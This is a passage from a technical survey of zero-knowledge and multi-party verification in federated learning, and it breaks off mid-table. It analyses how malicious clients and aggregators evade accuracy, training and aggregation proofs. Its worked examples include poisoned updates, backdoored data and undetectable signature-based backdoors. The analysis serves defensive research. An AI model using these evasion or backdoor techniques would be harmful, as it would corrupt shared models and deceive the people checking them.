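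Wang and colleagues tested 20 clients whose images contained different amounts of random noise. The server's reference set had 400 clean images. Selecting the four highest-ranked clients gave over 90% accuracy on MNIST, better than combining all 20 models. This shows that the ranking can filter out poor data, but no client tried to deceive the server. The timing tests covered models of at most 4,096 parameters.

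### Testing updates on other clients' data

A more direct check is whether an update improves the model's accuracy. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tests each client's model on other clients' private data, using secure multi-party computation instead of zero-knowledge proofs. Each client splits its update and a sample of its training data into secret shares for a group of computing parties, a majority of which must be honest. The experiments use three parties, so any two that colluded could read the updates and the samples.

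If m clients take part and c of them may be malicious, the protocol works as follows:

1. The parties choose 2c + 1 clients at random to supply test data for each update.
2. On each client's data, they compute the new model's accuracy minus the old model's accuracy.
3. They sort these scores, drop c/2 from each end and average the rest.
4. They keep the m − c updates with the highest averages, provided that these also meet a norm bound.

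The parties do all this on secret shares and reveal only the final aggregate, so nobody learns which updates passed.

Malicious clients can supply false test data to help each other and harm honest clients. Choi and colleagues assume the worst case, in which attackers can directly set their scores to 100 percentage points for malicious updates and −100 for honest ones. They prove that no other scores would help the attackers more.

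Dropping extreme scores does not always remove the false ones. With c = 2, five clients test each update. Suppose an honest update scores 1, 2 and 3 on honest clients' data, but two malicious clients each give it −100. The protocol drops one −100 and the 3, leaving an average of about −32. False scores are less likely to survive in larger groups. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, each update has 21 testers, of whom on average about two are malicious. The protocol drops five scores from each end, and the chance of more than five malicious testers is below 1%.

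The table shows accuracy after 500 training rounds when 10% of clients were malicious and adapted their attack to each defence. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Check | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound based on the median | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Cosine similarity | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
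| Distance from a reference update | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| SLVR | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

Against simpler attacks, such as added noise or reversed signs, every method kept CIFAR-10 accuracy between 77% and 80%, so SLVR's advantage appears almost entirely under the adaptive attacks. The poor result for cosine similarity does not apply directly to ByzSFL, because the tested version compares each update with the previous round's global update and accepts or rejects it whole. FLTrust's weighting and rescaling might do better.

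SLVR needs far more computation than a proof-based norm check because the parties have to run neural networks on secret-shared data. With ten clients and ten test images from each, the accuracy check for ResNet-18, an image classifier, took 262 seconds on a simulated local network and 35 minutes on a slower one. The check covered 30 combinations, each pairing an update with a test set. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, there would be 2,100. The parties can process many of them in parallel, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that scaling remains difficult.

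### Proving accuracy in zero knowledge

A client could instead prove its model's accuracy on a test set, as clients do in VerifBFL, a blockchain-based system. This is difficult because the proof has to cover every prediction. A small network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs performs 79,400 multiplications per image, so a direct proof for 1,000 images has to cover about 79 million. The work needed to prove a cosine check, by contrast, depends only on the number of parameters.

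*ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a related proof about the global model. Each client computes the model's loss, a measure of its error, on its own data and proves that the loss is below a threshold. The server counts the valid proofs to judge how well the model works across the clients. The count could reveal that the model has become worse, but it does not identify a harmful update.

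On MNIST, clients took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to evaluate the model and produce a proof, but Commey and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit checks only the comparison of the loss with the threshold, not the calculation of the loss. If the threshold is 0.5 and the true loss is 3.2, a client can enter 0.1 and obtain a valid proof. The reported time is therefore a poor estimate of how long it would take to prove a model's accuracy.

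### What a passing update can still do

Even a complete proof shows only that an update passed a particular test. Its value depends on who supplies the test data and what attackers know in advance.

| System | Who supplies the reference or test data | What a malicious client knows or controls |
|---|---|---|
| ByzSFL | key server | knows the reference update |
| VFEFL | server | knows the reference model |
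| Veri-CS-FL | server | knows the benchmark model |
| SLVR | other clients | controls its own test data |
| ZKP-FedEval | the client itself | controls all of its test data |

A client that knows the reference can copy it. In Veri-CS-FL, a copy of the benchmark has a cosine similarity of 1 with it and ranks first. Four clients that did no training could take all four places in the experiment described above. A proof of similarity does not show that the client trained anything, although Wang and colleagues say that their proofs prevent free-riding.

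Copying wastes places but does no direct damage. A poisoner can do more by combining the reference with a harmful change at right angles to it. An update with cosine c can have a share √(1 − c²) of its length in the harmful direction. FLTrust then multiplies the update by c, so the harmful part is

c · √(1 − c²)

times the length of the reference, before the server divides by the sum of the weights. This is largest when c is about 0.71, where it equals 0.5.

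The attacker may even have more influence than under a plain average. Suppose nine honest clients each have a cosine of 0.2 because their data differ from the server's, and the attacker chooses a cosine of 0.71. The attacker then has 28% of the total weight and moves the model in the harmful direction by 0.2 times the reference length. In a plain average of ten clients, with norms bounded by the reference length, it could move the model by only 0.1 times that length.

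Accuracy tests are also poor at detecting backdoors. If only five of 1,000 test images show green cars, a model that misclassifies all five loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy. Rizzini and colleagues distinguish a model's quality from whether participants followed the declared procedure. An accuracy proof shows that the client measured quality as prescribed, but it can't make the test more comprehensive.

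The experiments leave this problem largely open. The main attacks tested on SLVR were untargeted, and VFEFL's label-flipping test changed the labels of ordinary images. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also put backdoor examples in their own test data to raise the scores of malicious updates. The researchers' worst-case scores allow for this manipulation, but they measured its effect only on overall accuracy.

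### Honest clients with unusual data

Checks on direction or accuracy can also exclude honest clients. A hospital with unusual patients may submit an update that reduces accuracy on other hospitals' data, even though the shared model needs to learn from it. SLVR always drops the c lowest-scoring updates, so it excludes honest ones if there are fewer attackers than expected.

Wang and colleagues reply that honest updates usually point in broadly the same direction even when the data differ, and that choosing the top-ranked clients adapts better than a fixed threshold. But their formula compares models instead of updates, and selecting four of 20 clients excludes 16 even if all are honest. On handwriting data split by writer, their method learned faster than random selection. They attribute this to filtering out conflicts caused by differences in data, so the method may be excluding clients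 whose data are unusual.

Choi and colleagues tested how the checks handle changes in clients' data. They began with 100 clients that held handwritten digits, then repeatedly switched 20 clients to photographed house numbers or added 20 new clients with such photographs. Two rules with limits based on fixed public data rejected every update from the house-number clients because those updates were too large. A norm bound based on the median also struggled. SLVR adapted because its test data changed along with the clients' data. However, they ran SLVR without its norm check, which might have rejected many of the same updates.

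## Proving that the update came from honest training

Checks on size, direction or accuracy examine only the finished update, so a client can pass them without training. A training proof shows that the client started from the current global model, ran the declared training procedure on the dataset it committed to, and submitted the result.

With θ for the local model, the client proves that it knows a dataset D that matches its commitment and satisfies

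θ₀ = wₜ

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(θᵢ₋₁; Bᵢ) for each step i from 1 to S

Δ = θ_S − wₜ

Here S is the declared number of steps, η is the declared step size, Bᵢ is the batch that the training rule selects from D, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that batch. The client also proves that its hidden update is this Δ.

### What one step involves

Suppose a model with one weight w predicts w · x, and its loss is half the squared error. The weight is 0.5, η is 0.1, and the batch holds one example with x = 2 and the correct answer 3.

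| Part of the step | Calculation | What the client proves |
|---|---|---|
| Batch selection | picks (2, 3) | the example is in the committed dataset, and the rule selects it at this step |
| Forward pass | 0.5 · 2 = 1 | the prediction follows from the model and the example |
| Loss | 1 − 3 = −2 | this is the slope of the loss at that prediction |
| Backward pass | −2 · 2 = −4 | this is the gradient for the weight |
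| Weight change | 0.5 − 0.1 · (−4) = 0.9 | the new weight follows from the gradient |

The update is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

The work needed to prove training grows quickly with the size of the model and the dataset. The digit network from the previous section needs 79,400 multiplications per image for the forward pass and about 80,400 for the backward pass, so one pass over 600 images takes about 96 million. A norm proof handles each of the 79,400 weights once, so the training proof covers roughly 1,200 times as many operations.

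A proof of honest training also needs to cover how the client selects its batches. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight change for language models, but the client picks the batch before the proved part begins. Suppose a hospital commits to 500 scans of healthy patients and 500 of sick ones. If it can choose its own batches, it can train only on the healthy scans, and the proof of every step will still be valid. To prevent this, the training rule could require the client to derive its batches from a public random number drawn after it has committed to its data.

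### Why proving a step takes so long

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, while training uses fractions. Multiplying every value by 10 turns 0.7 into 7, but 7 · 7 = 49 then stands for 4.9 instead of 0.49. The client has to divide 49 by 10 and round to 5, which stands for 0.5. To show that it rounded correctly, the client proves that 49 = 5 · 10 − 1 and that the remainder, −1, lies between −5 and 4. Each rounding needs a small range proof like this for its remainder.

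Matrix multiplication makes up most of the training, but there is a shortcut for proving it. Suppose the client claims that

(1 2; 3 4) · (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where semicolons separate the rows. The verifier picks random weights, here 1 and 10 for the rows and 1 and 100 for the columns. The weighted rows of the first matrix add up to (31, 42), and the weighted columns of the second add up to (605, 807). Their inner product is 31 · 605 + 42 · 807 = 52,649. The same weights applied to the claimed result also give 52,649. If any entry were wrong, the two numbers would almost certainly differ for random weights from a large range.

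For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this replaces a billion multiplications with a few million. The client proves the remaining inner product with the sumcheck protocol, which halves the number of terms at each step, much like the folding in Bulletproofs.

Neural networks also use functions that additions and multiplications cannot express exactly. One solution is to approximate them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the exponential in the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with a short polynomial. The approximation is accurate only near zero. For an input of 5, the paper's fifth-order formula gives −0.09 instead of 0.99.

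The alternative is a public table of all valid inputs and outputs, from which the client proves that it took every pair it used. Consider a table for the function that replaces negative numbers with 0:

(−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2)

The verifier first turns each pair (x, y) into a single number, for example x + 10y, which gives −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. If the client used (−1, 0) twice and (2, 2) once, its numbers are −1, −1 and 22. The verifier picks a random β, such as 3, and the client proves that

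1/(3 − 1) + 1/(3 − 1) + 1/(3 + 22) = 2/(3 − 1) + 1/(3 + 22)

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by how often the client used it. The false pair (−1, 5) would become 49 and add 1/(β + 49) to the left side. The two sides could then be equal for only a few values of β, because no table entry produces a matching term.

Tables for large inputs would be enormous, so Liao and colleagues split each input into digits. For example, e^(−3.7) is e^(−3) · e^(−0.7), so two tables with ten entries each can replace one with a hundred. Their proof for the softmax function uses five digits, each with a table of 65,536 entries.

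Even with these shortcuts, proving one fine-tuning step on a large language model takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). AI chips are built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The client must also store and commit to every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one step allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The step fits on an 80 GB processor only because the client processes one layer at a time.

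### zkPPFL: linking thousands of proofs

The system by Xing and colleagues, which Rizzini and colleagues call zkPPFL, splits training into identical pieces and produces a Groth16 proof for each. The client must then show that each piece starts where the previous one ended. It can't publish the intermediate models, because the differences between them would reveal gradients.

The client therefore adds random masks to the weights. In the example above, with values multiplied by 10, the first piece ends with a weight of 9. With a mask of 40, the client publishes 49 as both the output of that piece and the input of the next. If the client used the same mask both times, the hidden weights are also equal.

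Groth16 normally needs the unmasked values, because the verifier raises a public element v to each of them. The client supplies a correction for the mask t:

v^(a + t) · v^(−t) = v^a

The verifier can run the usual check without seeing *a*. Short proofs like the four-step protocol from the background section show that the client knows the masks in its corrections and used matching masks in neighbouring pieces.

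The published algorithms link neighbouring pieces, but nothing ties the first piece to the current global model, and a mask hides that piece's input from the server. A malicious client could therefore start from a backdoored model, train it correctly for one step and obtain valid proofs. Clients could close this gap by revealing the first mask, since the global model is already public.

The other gap is that the data enter each proof as a secret input without any commitment, so a client can invent new data for every step. In the one-weight model with x = 1, a step changes w by 0.1 · (y − w). The client can move w from 0.5 to 10.5 by inventing an example with y = 100.5. Without limits on the data, a training proof can permit almost any update.

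Xing and colleagues designed the system against "lazy" clients that want a reward without training, and they assume that clients act maliciously only when they gain from it. They tested it on a machine with 4 GB of memory, using a small neural network that classifies iris flowers and a model that predicts house prices.

| | Iris flowers | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 75 | 90 |
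| Passes over the data | 1,200 | 500 |
| Setup | 950 s | 514 s |
| Number of proofs | 90,000 | 500 |
| Proving, per proof | 90 s | 50 s |
| Verifying, per proof | 26 s | 1.6 s |
| Proving one after another | 94 days | 7 hours |

Xing and colleagues report a total running time of about a minute when all the proofs run in parallel, which would require 500 processors for house prices. For the flowers, each proof takes 90 seconds even with 90,000 processors. They still had to split the work into separate proofs because, by their estimate, a single proof of the flower training would need at least 30 TB of memory and nearly 1,000 days for the setup.

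Proving the training in larger pieces mainly saves verification time. When each proof covers ten passes over the house-price data, total proving time falls only from 7 hours to 6, but total verification time falls from 13 minutes to under one minute.

### Federify and two designs from 2026

Federify, which Rizzini and colleagues also survey, uses Groth16 to prove all of local training, including the encryption of the result. This is feasible because its model is a naive Bayes classifier, which needs only simple statistics for each class. For example, if three sick patients have measurements of 2, 4 and 6, the count is 3, the sum is 12 and the sum of squares is 56, which give a mean of 4 and a variance of 56/3 − 16 ≈ 2.7. Training takes a single pass over the data, so the proof doesn't have to cover gradients or link successive training steps.

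Federify's proof is 22 KB, and a program on the Ethereum blockchain uses over 0.9 million gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, to check it. Rizzini and colleagues don't report how long the proof takes to generate. They also don't count Federify among the systems that verify the data, so clients could train on invented records.

The Groth16 proof in *ZK-HybridFL* covers the finished model's predictions and loss on a private test batch, so it is an accuracy proof like those in the previous section. It does not establish the paper's claim that only correctly trained updates can influence the shared record. A node could submit a copied model or one with a backdoor, as long as the loss on its own test batch is low. Nodes also benefit from choosing easy test examples, because other nodes build on the valid updates with the lowest loss.

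ZK-HybridFL reduces waiting by letting nodes publish an update and continue training while they generate the proof. By default, they have two epochs before a missing or failed proof leads to a challenge.

*Security and Verifiability in Federated Learning* (Ghanta, Pradhan et al., 2026) describes ZK-RBFL, a system that aims to prove both training and inference. Clients encrypt their updates and check each other's proofs. To keep the proofs manageable, the system uses LeNet, a small image network, which classified brain tumours with 94.22% accuracy. This shows that a simple network can handle the task, but it doesn't measure how much of the training the proofs cover. Proving the full claim would also require a link between the trained model and the encrypted update.

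### Proofs for larger models

Rizzini and colleagues cite figures of 6 to 22 minutes to prove one training step of a moderately sized image network. For language models, recent work has focused on LoRA adapters because the original weights stay fixed. The client still has to prove that it ran the whole model, but it has to prove gradients and weight changes only for the adapter.

| Work | What the client proves | Model size | Proving time |
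|---|---|---|---|
| zkLoRA | one LoRA step on one example | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | one LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | not reported | 17 to 31 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | a stated loss on an auditor's text | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 s for the operations covered |

Liao and colleagues measured zkLoRA, since renamed VeriLoRA, on an Nvidia A100 processor with 80 GB of memory. On the smallest model, 1,000 one-example steps would take 34 hours at 122 seconds per step. If each step also needs the 156 seconds for commitments, one client would need 77 hours for one training round.

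Longer texts take less time to prove per token. Xia and colleagues found that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, the part of the proof concerning the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds for both 64 and 2,048 tokens. The time for intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, the full proof took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40 GB processor has.

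Verification may also take longer than the original measurements suggest. Liao and colleagues report less than four seconds, but Xia and colleagues found that verifying took 14% to 31% as long as proving. At that rate, a proof that takes 327 seconds to generate would take at least 45 seconds to verify at each step, and the server has to check every client's proof.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the verifier's work by combining proofs. A combined proof for 10,000 steps is 2.6 MB, and a laptop can check it in 132 milliseconds. The client still has to prove every step, which would take almost two days at 17 seconds each. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes Kaizen, a system that similarly aims to combine proofs over many steps of neural-network training.

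The proving time in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* deserves some caution because it may mostly reflect the work on the adapter. It rose from 16.8 to 31.2 seconds when the adapter's rank, which determines its size, doubled from 8 to 16. If the proof covered all the calculations with the fixed weights, doubling the adapter should hardly change the total, since a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million weights and a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536.

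*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the committed model reaches a stated loss on public text, not that each training step was done correctly, so the computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the client trained. In federated learning, however, a client could pass this check by returning the global model unchanged if that model already reaches the required loss.

Federated systems do not appear to have adopted LoRA training proofs. The hardware requirements rule out phones, but a hospital could rent a suitable processor. Rizzini and colleagues call for a shared benchmark to test whether training proofs are practical for large numbers of devices or only for organisations.

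### Checking only some of the steps

A cheaper option is to check a random sample of the training. In a system by Li and colleagues that Rizzini and colleagues describe, the server repeats randomly chosen epochs with the help of protected hardware and compares the results with the client's update. If a client faked a share f of the steps and the server checks k random ones, the probability of catching it is

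1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Random checks are much better at stopping free-riding than poisoning. A single check catches a free-rider that faked every step, but ten checks have only about a 1% chance of catching a poisoner who trains correctly for 999 steps and replaces one. That one step can change the model as much as the attacker wants, unless another rule limits the size of the change.

### What a training proof stops

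A complete training proof blocks crafted updates. An attacker can't multiply its update by 30, reverse its signs or submit random numbers, because the result would no longer match the declared training. The attacker also can't add a second training goal, such as keeping a backdoored model close to the global model, unless the declared rule includes it.

A client that wants to save computation gains nothing by skipping the training, since the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training itself. But a client without useful data can still free-ride by inventing examples, and can even label them with the global model's own predictions. In the one-weight model, w = 0.5 predicts 1 for x = 2. If the client labels this example 1, the error and the update are both zero, so the client effectively returns the global model unchanged, with a valid proof of training.

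The client can also keep the proof short by committing to very little data. Requiring a minimum dataset size would prevent this, but the client could meet the requirement with copies of one example unless the proof also shows that the examples differ.

### Honest training on poisoned data

Training proofs do not stop data poisoning, because the attacker follows the training procedure exactly. A hospital could assign the label "healthy" to every scan that has a certain mark in the corner, commit to the labeled scans and train on them as prescribed. The proof would be valid even though the model would learn the backdoor.

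Some researchers nevertheless present proofs as a solution to poisoning in general. Gupta (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, says that verifying the clients' computations completely neutralised model poisoning. In the experiment, 10% of 1,000 nodes submitted gradients with reversed signs and exaggerated sizes. None of these attackers trained correctly on poisoned data, so the experiment tested only attacks that a training proof should block by definition.

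A training proof is useful to the extent that data poisoning is weaker than model poisoning. The RoFL experiments suggest that a good norm bound already narrows this difference, so a server that enforces such a bound would gain less protection from a training proof, which would also take far more computation than enforcing the bound.

The declared rule should also limit how much the data can affect the update. The invented answer of 100.5 in the zkPPFL example worked because nothing kept the answers within a realistic range. Range proofs on the inputs and labels would exclude it, and clipping would limit its effect. Rizzini and colleagues note that *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes proofs of clipping and of limits on how much the client samples from each source. An attacker could still mislabel examples within these limits.

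### One party with many identities

A training proof shows that a submission came from training, but not that different submissions came from different parties. An attacker can therefore open several accounts, register a different poisoned dataset for each, and train on each dataset correctly. If nine honest hospitals and an attacker with one account all have equal weight, the attacker contributes 10% of the average. With nine accounts, it contributes half.

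An attacker who uses many accounts needs more computation, because each account must have its own proof. But honest clients have to do the same work for each proof, and an attacker with rented processors may manage it more easily than a small clinic. Rizzini and colleagues suggest combining robust aggregation with deposits or quotas for participants, verified identities, or rules among organisations that know each other.

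### Why check the process at all

Tests of the finished model cannot reveal every backdoor, so there is more reason to check how clients trained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described undetectable backdoors in 2022, as mentioned in the background section.

In one of the constructions, the trainer adds a hidden component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, gives the answer the trainer wants. Only the trainer has the signing key, so querying the model won't let anyone else find an input that activates the backdoor. Someone who examined the network's weights might still notice the extra component.

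For certain simple types of model, a trainer can plant a backdoor while running the normal algorithm on the given data, by choosing the supposedly random numbers so that they contain the backdoor. Even someone with the full model and the training data cannot tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

A training proof would rule out the signature component, since the declared procedure does not produce one. To rule out the other backdoor, the proof would also have to show that the trainer could not influence the source of the random numbers. Clients in federated learning have less freedom here because they all start from the same global model, but they may still need random numbers to choose batches or add noise.

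These constructions are a weaker reason to check clients than to check a trainer that works alone, because a single client does not control the whole training process.

### Who could vouch for the data

George and colleagues suggest digital signatures as one way to support claims about where data came from. For example, a hospital scanner could sign each image at capture, and the client could prove that every image in its dataset has a valid signature. This would exclude invented images, though the proof would have to cover one signature check per image.

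The scanner can't verify the diagnosis, so a doctor or laboratory would have to sign the label, and the client would still have to trust their judgement. A dishonest hospital could also leave out genuine records to bias the model. Preventing this requires a list of all the records it should have included, for example from an auditor with access to the hospital's database.

Auditors can also examine committed data after training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a model provider commits to its dataset and model and proves that the model resulted from training. An auditor can later ask for the result of a chosen function on the hidden data, with a proof that the result is correct. The auditor could count the scans with each label or check for duplicates, but to find a backdoor, they would need to know what kind of pattern to look for.

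Some data has no independent record to check it against. A phone can sign the text that someone types on its keyboard, but an attacker can type whatever they want the model to learn.

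## Proofs by the aggregator

Even if every client trains honestly on genuine data, the aggregator can combine the updates incorrectly. Proofs by the aggregator let clients and auditors check that the updates were combined correctly.

### Three statements about the aggregator

*zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers an aggregator that drops updates, replaces them or adds fake ones. George and colleagues add that it could replay old messages, count an update twice or change the weights. A company running the server for a group of hospitals could favour one hospital by counting its update three times. It could also send different models to different hospitals.

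Rizzini and colleagues define three statements that together rule out this behaviour:

- **Correct admission:** the aggregator admitted exactly the submissions that pass the declared checks.
- **Correct aggregation:** the new model follows from the previous model and the admitted updates by the declared rule.
- **One result for all:** the aggregator cannot show different results to different verifiers without detection.

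| What the aggregator does | Statement that fails |
|---|---|
| Leaves out a valid update or admits an invalid one | correct admission |
| Replaces an admitted update, counts it twice or changes its weight | correct aggregation |
| Sends different models to different clients | one result for all |

The proof only partly protects against fake clients. An update without a valid signature from a registered client fails the admission check. But if the server has registered 20 invented clients, it can sign an update for each of them, and all three statements will still be true.

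### Why client proofs and aggregation proofs need each other

Suppose every update must lie between 0 and 10, and clients A, B and C hold 5, 3 and 9. The correct total is 17, but a dishonest client or a dishonest aggregator can raise it to 74:

- **Without client proofs:** B submits 60. The aggregator truthfully proves that 5 + 60 + 9 = 74.
- **Without an aggregation proof:** all three clients submit their real updates with valid range proofs. The aggregator counts B's update 20 times and announces 5 + 20 · 3 + 9 = 74.

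The range proof stops the first fraud, and the aggregation proof stops the second. If B and the aggregator collude, the aggregator could still admit the 60 despite its invalid range proof and add everything up correctly. To prevent this, either the aggregation proof must also cover the verification of every client's proof, or the verifiers must repeat those checks themselves.

### zkFL step by step

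In zkFL, each client has a signing key, and the clients know each other's public keys. A training round works as follows:

1. Each client trains and makes a Pedersen commitment to every parameter of its update, with a new random number for each. It signs the commitments.
2. The client sends the aggregator its update, the random numbers, the commitments and the signature.
3. The aggregator adds up the updates. It also multiplies the commitments, which gives a commitment to the total.
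4. The aggregator proves that the commitments contain the updates it received, that the total is their sum, and that the signatures are valid. It uses Halo2, a proof system from the cryptocurrency Zcash.
5. The clients receive the total, the commitment to it and the proof. They verify the proof before they start the next round.

In step 2, the aggregator receives every update unencrypted. The commitments hide the updates only from other parties, such as the computers that verify proofs in the blockchain version. Unlike secure aggregation, which protects against a server that tries to learn the clients' data, zkFL protects against a server that computes the wrong result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their aggregator could try to reconstruct training data from the updates, but they leave this problem to future work.

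### What the zkFL proof leaves open

The aggregator could omit a commitment from the list that the proof refers to. If it leaves out both C's commitment and C's update, it can produce a valid proof that the remaining updates add up to 5 + 3 = 8. Wang and colleagues argue that dropping an update invalidates the proof, but this is true only if the verifier knows which commitments should be on the list. C can notice that its own commitment is missing. The other clients could require a signature from every selected client, but then a single dropout would stop the round.

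A shared record of submissions solves this problem. In the system by Lesaignoux and colleagues, clients publish their commitments on a bulletin board before a deadline, and verifiers build the list themselves. George and colleagues guarantee correct aggregation only for updates the server recorded, and suggest a public append-only log to catch any it did not record.

The zkFL steps also don't connect the proof to the total that clients receive. The total is a secret input to the proof, and only its commitment is public. Since a Pedersen commitment could contain any number, a client can't tell whether it matches the total they received. The aggregator could send one client the true total of 17 and another a false total of 20, with the same commitment and valid proof.

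The aggregator can close this gap by also sending the clients the sum of the random numbers. In the toy group, the product of the commitments to 5 and 3 was 2. If the aggregator announces a total of 8 and a random sum of 6, the clients can check that 2⁸ · 3⁶ also gives 2. With a false total of 9, the result would be 4.

For a plain sum, this check makes the Halo2 proof unnecessary. The clients can check the signatures and multiply the commitments themselves, and they need the same list of commitments to verify the Halo2 proof. It also works when the updates are hidden from the server. In RoFL, the server never sees individual updates but learns their sum and the total mask, so it could publish both along with the clients' commitments. General-purpose proofs are more useful when the aggregation rule is more complicated than a sum.

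### What zkFL costs

Rizzini and colleagues list these times for one round with 32 clients, based on the zkFL experiments with two image classifiers:

| | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11.2 million | 23.5 million |
| Aggregator: generating the proof | 15 min | 55 min |
| Each verifier: checking the proof | 7.5 min | 27 min |

In the basic version, every client has to verify the proofs, which would take each one 45 hours over 100 rounds with ResNet50. Wang and colleagues say that clients with limited resources can do this without significant overhead, but they ran their tests on a machine with an Nvidia Tesla T4 graphics processor. Clients also need 10 to 20 minutes per round to commit to a ResNet18 update, and 25 to 45 minutes for the larger ResNet34.

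It is less clear how much extra data a client has to upload. For ResNet50, the zkFL paper gives the size of the commitments as 497 MB in one place and about 980 MB in another. At 32 bytes per commitment, the model's 23.5 million parameters would take 753 MB.

### Hashes and folding

*zkFDL* (Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi, 2023) uses Groth16 for the aggregator's proof. The public inputs include the aggregated result and a hash of each update, while the updates are secret inputs. As in zkFL, the aggregator has to know the updates to generate the proof.

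VerifBFL, in which clients also prove their model's accuracy, uses Nova, a proof system designed for computations that repeat the same step, such as adding one client's update after another. Nova folds two claims of the same form into one instead of proving each step separately.

For example, suppose the claims are 2 · 3 = 6 and 4 · 5 = 20. The verifier picks a random number, such as 10, and the prover adds 10 times each number in the second claim to the matching number in the first. This gives 42, 53 and 206. These numbers satisfy

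42 · 53 = (1 + 10) · 206 − 10 · 4

The 4 in the correction depends only on the original claims, so the prover has to commit to it before the verifier picks the random number. If the second claim were 4 · 5 = 21, the correction would have to be 10 · 15 instead. The 15 depends on the random number, so a cheating prover would have to guess the random number in advance.

The aggregator can fold each new step of the computation into a single running claim, then prove only the final claim. This saves memory because the aggregator never has to process the whole computation at once. *zkFL-Health* (2025), a design for medical models, uses the folding scheme Nova to save memory when a model has more than 8 million parameters. Its aggregator proves a weighted average instead of a plain sum.

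Rizzini and colleagues tested VerifBFL with five clients and a small digit-recognition network. They report that proving the aggregation took 2.2 seconds and verifying it took 0.5 seconds, after a one-time setup of 106 seconds. VPFL, which uses additively homomorphic commitments, took 1.3 seconds to prove an aggregation of 100 clients' updates and 0.7 seconds to verify it, also with a small digit-recognition network. These times are not directly comparable with those for zkFL, which were measured on models with millions of parameters.

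### Blockchains as public verifiers

A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together and that participants can only add to. Rizzini and colleagues distinguish two ways to use one in federated learning. In a passive role, it stores commitments or models so that auditors can inspect them later. In an active role, it also runs a program, called a smart contract, that verifies proofs during training, so it can reject a wrong result before clients use it.

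A smart contract can combine the updates itself, which makes an aggregation proof unnecessary. Xing and colleagues do this, as does Federify. However, public blockchains charge for computation and storage. Federify's aggregation uses over 0.7 million gas even with its simple model, and Wang and colleagues calculate that storing a 1 MB model on Ethereum would take 625 million gas.

Combining the updates off the blockchain and having the blockchain check a proof is usually cheaper than combining them on the blockchain. In zkFDL, verification takes about 1.4 million gas for 10 clients and 1.8 million for 20. If gas use kept rising at this rate, 1,000 clients would need about 41 million gas per round.

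The blockchain version of zkFL moves verification from the clients to the computers that maintain the blockchain. These computers check the proof and record a hash of the commitment to the total, which clients in the next round look up instead of verifying the proof themselves. The clients have to wait until the record is final, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin.

Wang and colleagues put the storage cost at 20,000 gas, but this covers only the hash. The verifying computers also need every client's commitments, and they can take up to 27 minutes to check a proof. Ethereum adds a new block every 12 seconds, so an ordinary smart contract could not run a check this long.

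A shared record also helps ensure that all clients get the same model. In zkFL-Health, the blockchain stores a hash of the new model, and clients compare it with the hash of the model they downloaded. If the aggregator sends one client a different model, that client's hash will not match. This check requires only a record that all clients can read, so a group of hospitals could use an ordinary append-only log instead of a public blockchain.

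Verification cannot force the aggregator to keep working. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) points out that moving aggregation off the blockchain creates the risk that training will stop if the computer that combines the updates stops.

### Proving a robust aggregation rule

Proving that the aggregator averaged the updates correctly does not limit the effect of poisoned updates, so Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a proof for a rule that first excludes updates pointing in an unusual direction.

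FLTrust compares updates with a reference from trusted data, but this rule uses the clients' own combined update as the reference:

1. Each client publishes commitments to its update, scaled to a fixed length as described earlier, and to the original length. As in zkFL, the aggregator also receives the numbers inside the commitments.
2. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates to get the reference r. It computes the inner product of r with each scaled update u and proves that the results are correct.
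3. For each client, the aggregator commits to 1 if the cosine similarity reaches a public threshold T, and to 0 otherwise. It proves that each choice is correct.
4. It multiplies each scaled update by this 0 or 1 and by the original length, then averages the accepted updates. It proves these calculations too.

If L is the fixed length, the aggregator can avoid the division and square roots in the cosine by showing that

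(r · u)² ≥ T² · ‖r‖² · L² and r · u ≥ 0

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the minus sign from updates that point the opposite way.

Suppose L is 5, T is 0.8, and the scaled updates are those in the table. The reference is (4, 11), with a squared length of 137, so the right side of the first condition is 0.64 · 137 · 25 = 2,192.

| Client | Scaled update | r · u | (r · u)² | Committed value |
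|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 49 | 2,401 | 1 |
| B | (3, 4) | 56 | 3,136 | 1 |
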